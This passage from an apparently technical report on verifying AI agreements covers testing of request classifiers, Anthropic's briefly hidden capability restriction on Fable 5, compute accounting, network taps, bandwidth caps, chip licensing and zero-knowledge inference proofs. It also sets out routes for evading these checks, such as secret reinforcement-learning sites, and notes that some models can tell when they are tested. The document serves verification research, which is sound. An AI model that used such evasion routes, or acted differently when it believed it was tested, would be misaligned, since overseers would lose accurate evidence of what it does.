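A gateway that only compares addresses will block the same messages whether or not the agent suspects a test. But if the verifier plants a request by asking an agent to send a message, the agent may decline, and the message never reaches the gateway. The verifier must leave such attempts out of n. If the agent declines 100 of 300 requests and the gateway blocks the other 200, the upper bound on the gateway's failure rate is 1.5 per cent, not 1 per cent. The verifier can avoid refusals by sending messages directly to the gateway, but those messages may be easier to distinguish from messages written by agents.

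### When the boundary is a classifier

The list of addresses in limit B leaves no doubt about which messages to block. Other rules, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, require judgement, and developers often enforce them with a classifier. Some lawful requests closely resemble forbidden ones, so the classifier will block some lawful requests and allow some forbidden ones.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, examines a related problem, a classifier that decides which changes a self-improving system may make to itself. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two conditions:

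δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The condition on δ gives the system some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, no matter how long it runs. The condition on TPR excludes gates that achieve this by eventually rejecting almost everything, which would stop the system from improving.

Scrivens tested eighteen classifier configurations on random changes to a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19 per cent of the changes were safe. None of the configurations met both conditions. One accepted 37 per cent of the unsafe changes and 42 per cent of the safe ones over 500 steps. Another avoided most unsafe changes only because it rejected everything after step 42. Even a deep network that had classified every training example correctly accepted unsafe changes.

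These failures are not very surprising, because any gate with a constant error rate fails the condition on δ. Even if it accepts only one unsafe change in a billion, the sum of its error rates grows without limit. A 500-step experiment also can't show whether that sum stays finite over endless steps. The general claim therefore rests mainly on a theorem that if safe and unsafe changes overlap enough, reducing δ quickly also reduces TPR.

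The theory's results for a fixed number of steps are more useful to a verifier. Suppose the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change, summed over 500 steps, may not exceed 1. If the averages for safe and unsafe changes are two standard deviations apart, even the best possible classifier would accept at most 95 of 500 safe changes. If they are half a standard deviation apart, it would accept about four. A classifier strict enough to stop nearly every forbidden request may also block much lawful work.

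Scrivens recommends a different kind of gate, which starts from a version known to be safe and accepts only changes too small to make it unsafe. It accepted no unsafe changes in most of the experiments, but in one of five runs of a harder robot-arm task it accepted six in 400 checks. Scrivens also tried this gate while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and periodically checked the model's safety with prompts. In one run, a ten-prompt check rejected none of 42 versions. In another, a 50-prompt check rejected 20 of 49, and the final version did not pass. A model that passes all ten prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, so the shorter check was not strong evidence of safety.

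The work is a preprint by one author, Scrivens, who also wrote the paper the theorem comes from. The largest system in the classifier tests had 1,824 parameters, and Scrivens did not test changes chosen by an attacker. The theorem doesn't apply when permitted and forbidden cases never overlap, so it is not an argument against a gateway that compares addresses with a list.

### Blocks, model refusals and hidden restrictions

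Anthropic's classifiers check requests to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as hacking, biology and the development of advanced AI. A verifier who tests these classifiers must distinguish requests they block from requests the model itself refuses. A billing guide from Anthropic explains that the API labels both as "refusal" but names the classifier when one blocked the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the category for AI development is "frontier_llm", and the category field is empty when a refusal fits no named category. Only refusals with a named category count as tests of the classifiers.

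Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The system card originally said that the model would give less effective help with AI development work, such as designing AI chips or building the systems used to train large models. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It listed three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations, and using a small amount of extra training to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

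Anthropic deliberately gave the user a worse answer instead of blocking the request or having the model refuse it. A verifier who sent planted requests and counted refusals would have found none.

The restriction applied to 0.03 per cent of traffic, so 300 ordinary requests would have had only a 9 per cent chance of including any that triggered it. A verifier who suspected the restriction could have planted requests about AI development, but would still have had to judge whether the answers were worse than they should have been. The clearest way to tell is to give the same tasks to an unrestricted version of the model. Mythos 5 might have served as that version, but only selected partners could use it.

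The system card's coding benchmark results show how large such a comparison would need to be. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, and visible safeguards switched 20.9 per cent of its attempts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent. Testers can recognise a visible block from a single request, but if the switch had been hidden and they had compared only the scores, they would have needed about 1,360 independent attempts with each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

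AI researchers objected strongly to the hidden restriction. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reported the day after the release that Anthropic had apologised and would make the restriction visible. The system card's changelog for 11 June confirms that Anthropic changed the safeguard as well as its description. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user is told. In the programming interface, the request is blocked by default and the response gives a reason. Another section of the revised card confirms that Anthropic replaced the initial version, which modified the model's capabilities while the model was running.

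Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the restriction: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." The company added that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so wrongly affect fewer requests. The concern about probing is reasonable, because an attacker can use visible refusals to learn what gets through, but a verifier needs the same information to test the boundary. A developer could give a trusted verifier more detail than it gives the public, though this would not answer the objection that customers should know when they are receiving a deliberately weakened answer.

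Visible safeguards also make wrongful blocks easier to find. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that during launch week, the question "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to a weaker model. The question soon received a normal answer. Verifiers should plant lawful requests as well as prohibited ones, because a boundary that blocks everything would pass any test that uses only prohibited requests.

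The classifier for AI development remained in use after the launch. An Anthropic help page lists it among those with the lowest rates of wrongful blocking as of September 2026, and Anthropic's page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also includes it. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that this classifier blocks before the model answers. A verifier that sent thousands of planted requests would have to pay for them and could look like an attacker unless it told Anthropic in advance.

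Requests planted from a customer's account also test only the boundary customers face. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was restricting other people's frontier AI research while using its best model for its own. A verifier checking a limit on Anthropic's own AI development would need to plant requests from inside the company, through the systems its researchers and agents use.

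## Checking training limits from outside the computation

A forbidden training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. A verifier can therefore check limit A without seeing the weights, by putting the boundary around the chips instead of around requests. The verifier can then measure how much work the chips do, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them.

### Compute accounting

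In compute accounting, the developer declares every job its chips ran. The verifier checks that the jobs are genuine and that they add up to nearly all the work the cluster could have done. For limit A, the declared jobs must cover more than 92 per cent of the example cluster's yearly capacity of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, because a forbidden run needs only 7.9 per cent of that capacity.

The idea goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun parts of them to check that the recorded runs had produced the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

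Later proposals keep the reruns and the tracking, but many replace the software on the chip with separate devices that are easier to secure against a hostile owner. These proposals also cover chips used for inference, which means running finished models for customers, because a developer could claim to be running inference while secretly training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four claims. If all four are true, no large forbidden use of chips remains. Applied to limit A, they look like this:

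| Claim to verify | Example of a violation | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as declared | A month declared as inference was really training | Reruns of randomly chosen parts of jobs |
| Declared jobs obey the rule | The developer openly declares a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and hopes nobody adds it up | The number of operations in each declared run |
| Known clusters did nothing else | An extra job runs alongside the declared ones | Power meters, network taps |
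| There are no other clusters | About 8,000 chips train for a year at a secret site | Chip tracking, informants, intelligence |

A developer that cheats will choose the claim that is hardest to check, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part. The developer can also split a violation into parts. If it hides work that uses 4 per cent of the cluster's capacity at the known site and does the same amount elsewhere, the total just exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each check, for example by half, to allow for this.

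Checking declared jobs takes surprisingly few samples. Suppose false declarations cover 7.9 per cent of the cluster's chip time, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen slices of equal size. With 37 slices, the chance of picking at least one false one is 95 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.079)^37 ≈ 0.95

This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration. It also says nothing about work that the developer left out.

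To find omitted work, the verifier needs to know the cluster's capacity, which depends on utilisation. The capacity estimate of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP assumes 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer's engineers quietly raise utilisation to 43.2 per cent, the cluster can finish all the declared work and still have about 10^26 FLOP left for undeclared work. All 37 reruns would still succeed, because every declared job would be real.

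Baker and colleagues propose analogue sensors to catch this, such as meters that record each chip's power draw. Hidden work should leave at least one of three signs: the declared jobs seem slower than necessary, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use does not fit them. But to recognise a job as too slow, the verifier must know how fast the best engineers could run it. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems, and in the example it would have to be accurate to about three percentage points.

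### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how rival states could use taps without revealing business secrets. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. His design has four steps:

1. A tap hashes all the data going in and out of a group of chips and sends only the hashes out of the building.
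2. The developer keeps the data, or the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer feeds the matching data into isolated computers on its own premises. They compare it with the hashes, rerun the declared job and report whether it passed.

The verifier chooses which hashes to check only after it has received them, as it does when it samples a log. If the data for a chosen hash is missing or doesn't match, the developer fails the check.

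Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because the developer, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer for the reruns, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match. The parts that both sides must trust are much simpler, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that divides a light signal. Cankaya prefers simple parts because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

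The taps miss anything that stays inside the group of chips. For inference, a group can be a few hundred chips, and the questions and answers all pass through the tap. A rerun can show that the declared model produced a particular answer, but not that the chips were otherwise idle. To record training directly, the verifier would need to draw the perimeter around a whole training cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it. It is still unclear whether tapping those cables is practical at scale.

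Data could also leave without using a data cable, for instance as radio signals or as variations on a power line. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be held below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminated. At one kilobit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to send.

Even honest developers will sometimes fail a check, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and change a result. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every such fault as cheating, but if the verifier excuses them all, a cheater can blame its violations on faults. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate the rest.

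He would also collect far more evidence than limit A requires. He expects totals such as training FLOP to be too coarse to stop secret AI development, so his taps would capture enough to identify each pass through a model. That would support many other rules, including a list of permitted models. He aims for a system that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The proposal is still a working draft, and he leaves open basic matters such as how to install the taps securely and power them.

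### Caps on bandwidth between servers

A simpler device can limit how much data passes between groups of chips without recording the data. In ordinary training, many copies of a model process different examples and combine their gradients after every step, but copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with one another.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the data exchanged in training and inference, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, its gradients total about 1.3 terabytes per step. If a step lasts ten seconds, each copy of the model has to exchange roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model needs only about 10^6 bytes per second. A bandwidth cap between the two figures should make training impractical while hardly affecting inference.

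Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose supervisor works at MIRI, tested this on two servers with two chips each. They measured the traffic between the servers during several kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| **Proposed cap** | **1 megabyte per second** |
| Training with infrequent exchanges | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
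| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |

The training with infrequent exchanges used a published method called DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for hundreds of steps before the servers combine their results. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the alarm still detected the training. If the two runs took about the same time, DiLoCo's average traffic was only about 20 times the cap, compared with 2,000 times for ordinary training. Better methods could reduce this margin further.

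An enforced cap can be useful even if it only slows training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable cap would slow it by a factor of about 100. The 29-day run in the example would then take almost eight years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype shows that the difference in traffic exists, but it doesn't show that a cap would hold against a cheating developer. Its monitor is software on the developer's own machines, so the developer could easily falsify the readings. The monitor took readings only every 15 seconds and covered only some of the possible connections. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for loading, perhaps using a server that lets the verifier check each model first. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less confident in the details, and they want tests on larger, more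 realistic clusters.

Limit A also permits training below 10^26 FLOP, and a cap would restrict lawful and forbidden runs alike. A cap would therefore suit chips that the developer has set aside for inference. If the developer capped 70,000 of its chips and kept 30,000 for training, those 30,000 could do 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and a forbidden run would take 26 per cent of that. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for only about 74 per cent of the training chips' capacity, which is much easier than accounting for 92 per cent of the whole cluster's.

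Chips inside a capped group can still train together, but too slowly to matter for limit A. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. At the example cluster's speed, such a group would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning

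These figures describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and every copy of the model constantly exchanges gradients with the others. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. The attempts are inference, and updating the weights takes much less computation than they do. In data from a network tap or power meter, these attempts can look much like inference for customers.

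*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that caps on communication might hardly slow reinforcement learning, because a developer could generate attempts on its monitored chips and calculate the updates in a small secret data centre. The essay assumes that 5 per cent of the developer's chips are hidden. It considers this split workable because reinforcement learning can discard most attempts without learning much more slowly. The developer would still need to move new weights into the monitored chips and useful attempts out of them, which the essay considers feasible despite the protections in current prototypes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the same weakness and leave a full analysis to later work.

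The first remedy for limit A is a legal rule that counts the computation spent on attempts as well as on updates. Otherwise, a developer could use any amount of reinforcement learning without reaching the cap. Under this rule, the verifier would have to establish that chips declared as serving customers weren't generating attempts for a new model.

According to the essay, any one of three stricter measures would probably make such training impractical with today's algorithms. The first is to rerun outputs accurately enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could hide anything else, compared with about 1 per cent in current prototypes. The second is to wipe memory frequently, and the third is to prove that declared work occupies more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory.

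For a memory wipe, the verifier has the developer fill the chips' memory with random data, which overwrites any undeclared model. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data and times the replies. Cankaya gives about 0.1 microseconds for reading a server's own memory and one to two microseconds for fetching data from another server. A late reply would therefore suggest that the data is stored elsewhere and that the local memory may contain something the developer wants to keep. Cankaya doesn't know of any demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing replies.

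The wipe must be almost complete. A hundred chips with 192 gigabytes each have 19,200 gigabytes of memory, so a one-gigabyte model would fit into 0.005 per cent of it. Wipes must also be frequent, because they don't affect work done between them. The essay calls for a wipe every few minutes, but Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes and filling its drives takes hours. At those speeds, the chips would spend all their time being wiped. The essay itself calls wipes "maybe impractical".

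Proof of work and proof of memory apply compute accounting to individual servers. The verifier reruns a sample of declared requests, measures the chip time or memory they need, and scales this up to all the requests. The total must come close to the servers' capacity. Any unexplained capacity could be used for secret work, so the result depends on how precisely the verifier can measure capacity.

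In the example, the developer could hide 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year if 5 per cent of the cluster's capacity were left unexplained. This is below limit A's cap unless the developer adds it to the compute used for a declared model or at a secret site.

The essay's figures are rough, as its author had studied the question for about a week. The author first called it an open question whether anyone could introduce such measures quickly. According to a later, more hopeful note, proof of memory and accurate reruns are probably workable, and some prototypes should appear within months. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find new algorithms that get round the measures, if they can at all. The delay could be much shorter if AI systems were already inventing algorithms quickly.

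### Chips that need a licence

Unlike taps and caps, which work only where the verifier can install them, a licence built into the chip would work anywhere. The chip would stop, or run very slowly, unless it regularly received a signed message permitting it to continue.

If each licence lasted 30 days, a chip running at the example's usual speed could do about 10^21 FLOP before it needed a new one. A secret cluster that received no new licences would need more than 96,000 chips to complete a forbidden run in that time. With seven-day licences, it would need more than 400,000.

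Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put the control in a secure processor next to the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a processor that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or decide which other chips it may connect to. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would destroy the chip. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

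Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features built into current chips could withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A separate device like a FlexHEG would be easier to replace, but making it tamper-proof is still a serious technical problem.

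Licences also create a new danger, because whoever issues them can switch off someone else's computers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which countries hold keys to one another's AI hardware and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would strongly deter cheating, but it could also be used for blackmail. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. Another of their options is to let the developer issue its own licences from a few known chips while the verifier monitors them. The verifier would then see how many chips were running but could not stop them.

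### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analogue sensors combined with reruns. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence services.

They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a capable state could evade the technical layers until engineers have done much more research. The layers that rely on people could start sooner because they need little new technology.

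Whistleblowers are useful because a large secret project needs many people. Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. It could also use AI systems in place of some staff.

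*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests whistleblower rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Interviews may reveal contradictions between what staff say and what the developer has declared. Scher would add lie detectors, although polygraphs haven't been shown to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look next. But innocent people would also fail such tests, so a verifier shouldn't treat a failed test as proof.

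Intelligence services can look for chip rentals, unusual hiring and communications between researchers. They don't need the other country's permission, but they may be unable to show their evidence to a third party without revealing how they obtained it.

The six layers probably do not fail independently. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence can all fail because a small, loyal group keeps a secret. In that case, the chance that all three miss the violation is closer to 50 per cent.

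### Undeclared data centres

At the example's usual speed, about 8,000 chips can do 10^26 FLOP in a year. A developer with that many chips at a secret site can break limit A while accounting perfectly for its 100,000 declared chips.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and a government may be able to disguise a data centre or spread one training run over several small ones. Inspectors could count the chips at known sites and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip's replies to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, because a signal takes longer to travel further. This method fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies.

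Random checks can make the counting manageable. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 8,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 373 chips chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that has been moved:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^373 ≈ 0.95

The inspectors must be able to identify each chip, and the state must not have time to bring missing chips back. Inspectors also can't use this method to find chips that nobody registered, including those made before the tracking began or smuggled out of a factory.

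*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a median error of 15 per cent for past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment. According to the paper, chips should be easier to count than missiles, but it would still be hard to rule out that China had diverted 5 per cent of its chips to secret sites. How much that matters for limit A depends on how many chips the state has. If it had two million chips like those in the example, 5 per cent would be another 100,000, enough for a forbidden training run every 29 days.

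The problem also gets harder over time. As factories make more and faster chips, a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of the world's supply. If algorithms improve too, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer FLOP, so a cap of 10^26 restricts them less each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a given amount of computation or a given ability out of reach indefinitely, but they see it as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

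### Limits on research

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a cap on computation doesn't stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. So some proposals for halting AI development would also ban certain research. Scher, a MIRI researcher who helped draft an international agreement of this kind, examines how countries could verify such a ban without deciding exactly what it should cover.

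Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed computing capacity equal to fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP. The example cluster can perform 10^21 FLOP in 25 seconds, and limit A's cap is 100,000 times that amount. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every set of eight chips in the world.

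Some ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers have to test the promising ones with more computation. These larger tests give the verifier another chance to detect the research. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters, perhaps automatically, for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret group could still develop a new algorithm on its own chips, but couldn't easily use it on the largest clusters. The group could still use the algorithm in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

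The review is one of 28 measures Scher lists. Most of the others have little to do with the chips. Known AI companies could register their research plans in advance. They could also accept full-time inspectors, as American nuclear power plants have done since 1978. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, although Scher notes that this would not stop a skilled cheater.

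He also suggests testing new models for improvements that their declared computation and methods don't explain. Such a gain would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a violation, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how able a model will be from what went into it, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

Probably only tens of thousands of people could currently advance the most capable models, and Scher thinks this makes it possible to watch for banned work. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Monitoring could become much harder once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, and so would have few potential whistleblowers.

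For declared companies, Scher favours automated review of code and of the text that AI systems read and write. A reviewing program could report only that some code appears to break the ban, without showing the code to human inspectors. The verifier would still need to know that the program had received all the code and that nobody had deceived it.

Who carries out the checks matters as much as the method. *Article IX*, a draft treaty article on verifying research limits, would have each country set up its own agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. Such an agency could deal with a disobedient company, but if the government ran a secret project, it would be policing itself. Scher therefore considers international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress political opponents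 or legitimate research.

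## Proving facts about weights that stay hidden

A verifier can sometimes learn what it needs to know about a model's weights without seeing them. It may only want to know whether the model that passed a safety test is the one serving customers, or how a model scores on a secret test. A developer can answer such questions in three ways. It can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about a computation and reveals nothing else. It can run agreed test code on attested hardware, a sealed processor that signs a statement about which code it is running. Or it can agree to recomputation, in which the verifier picks logged outputs and has them generated again in a secured room on the developer's site.

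### Checking a computation without repeating it

To prove inference in zero knowledge, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes every weight in a model without revealing any of them. For each reply, the developer then produces a proof that the committed model gave that reply to the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt and reply can check the proof.

A reply depends on billions of multiplications, and the check has to be much quicker than repeating them. Polynomials make this possible. In simplified form, suppose one step of the model multiplies n pairs of numbers:

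aᵢ × bᵢ = cᵢ for i = 1, 2, …, n

Let A(x) be the polynomial of degree below n that passes through the first list, so that A(1) = a₁, A(2) = a₂ and so on. B(x) and C(x) do the same for the other two lists. All n multiplications are correct if and only if there is a polynomial Q(x) for which

A(x) × B(x) − C(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n) × Q(x)

because the right-hand side is zero at every whole number from 1 to n. If even one multiplication is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and they can agree at fewer than 2n values of x. The verifier can therefore test the equation at a single random x. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, draws its test values from about 2^124 possibilities. With that many, and n equal to a million, a false claim has roughly one chance in 10^31 of passing.

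The developer must commit to its lists before it learns x. Otherwise, it could choose false numbers that satisfy the equation at that one point. In practice, the developer derives x from a hash of its commitments, so anyone can check the proof later. Random numbers mixed into the lists stop the proof from revealing the weights.

Solberg points out that a cryptographic proof is the only kind of evidence about inference that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the developer's chips, staff or building, but the developer has to do far more computing.

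### FlashProve

Until recently, these proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's technical report, reports that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens of the same model per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

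| Step | Who does it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Developer, once for about 16 million requests | About 39 minutes |
| Prove a reply | Developer | Roughly 70 to 95 times the chip time of ordinary prompt processing |
| Send the evidence | Developer | One commitment of 6.5 MB, then about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request |
| Check a proof | Verifier | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a graphics chip |

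Suppose each of the ten million daily messages in the running example came from one 1,024-token request to a model like Maverick. Proving them all would keep about 1,080 H100s busy around the clock and produce 190 terabytes of proofs a day. The developer would also have to renew the commitment every day and a half.

Proving a sample of replies takes much less computation than proving all of them. If the developer first commits to all its replies and the verifier then picks 300 at random, one H100 can generate the proofs in about 47 minutes. If every proof passes and covers a whole reply, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the replies came from another model.

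Solberg explains that FlashProve's default setting checks only one token of a reply, the model's top-scoring continuation of the text before it. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, and the researchers measured no loss of speed from using it. Even with this setting, a reply that someone has cut short will pass as a shorter reply.

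The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, far less than many real conversations. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae reports that the time a proof takes to generate could also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for future work.

Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The proofs also cover a slow reference verifier but not the fast one, although the two agreed on every test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Both sides have a reason to do so, because a bug in the fast verifier could let a false proof through, and a bug in the prover, which also lacks a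 formal guarantee, could leak the developer's weights.

### Integer arithmetic and ordinary inference

These proofs work with exact whole numbers, but chips normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The result can then depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, for example:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

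A chip adds thousands of numbers at each step, and Solberg notes that the order of addition can change with the software and with the number of requests the chip handles together. This usually makes no visible difference, but occasionally it changes which token scores highest, and every later token is then generated from different text.

FlashProve avoids the problem by proving an integer version of the model. The integer version often disagrees with the ordinary one, however. By Solberg's account, its preferred token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If the differences were independent, even the lower rate would leave a 100-token reply with little chance of matching throughout:

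0.932^100 ≈ 0.09 per cent

Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary inference with the integer model's choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position. A verifier who required an exact match would therefore accuse almost every honest developer that serves its model in the usual way.

FlashProve's looser setting accepts tokens other than the integer model's top-ranked one. This reduces false accusations, but Ticong points out that passing the check doesn't establish how the text was generated. A developer could generate the reply with a cheaper model and still pass, provided its tokens stayed within the tolerance.

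Solberg's answer is to serve the integer model to customers, so that the proof and the service match exactly. A *Sable* proof covers every token of the reply, the point where it stops, and any random choices made in generating it. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights takes 92.5 seconds on one chip, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and costs about 6.4 cents.

The developer would have to switch its whole service to an integer version of its model, which behaves slightly differently. On one set of texts, the integer version chose the same token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. The loss of quality was smaller than that figure suggests. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. *Sable* does not suit secret weights yet, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge.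 Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

Another approach is to run inference as usual and prove only parts of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, has the developer commit to the intermediate results of each reply. The proof then covers a random sample of these results, each of which must match a recalculation to within a rounding tolerance the developer fixed in advance. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k.

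A cheating developer that derives the sample from its own hashes can throw away an unlucky draw and try again. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half of the computation is bad, 105 samples keep the chance of success small even so:

2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^−41, or less than one in a trillion

By default, the scheme draws 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. At this setting, a developer can skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Catching a developer who skips a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples in total.

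Song's tolerances rejected no honest results among 1.85 million blocks of computation from five models. The largest model for which the prototype has proved a complete reply with a full-sized sample has only 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took about 103 times as long as generating the reply.

### Attested hardware

A sealed processor can run a test at close to normal speed. An audit would go like this:

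1. The developer and the verifier agree on a test program, and each computes its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into memory that nobody outside can read. It signs the program's hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends in the weights and the verifier sends in the test questions, each encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
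4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed result, such as a score or a single "pass" or "fail".

Because the developer never sees the questions and the verifier never sees the weights, this method suits the biological-weapons test that Harack describes, where both sides have something to hide. The developer can also limit how much an inspector could steal by restricting the program's output. If the program releases one bit a week, at most 52 bits leave in a year.

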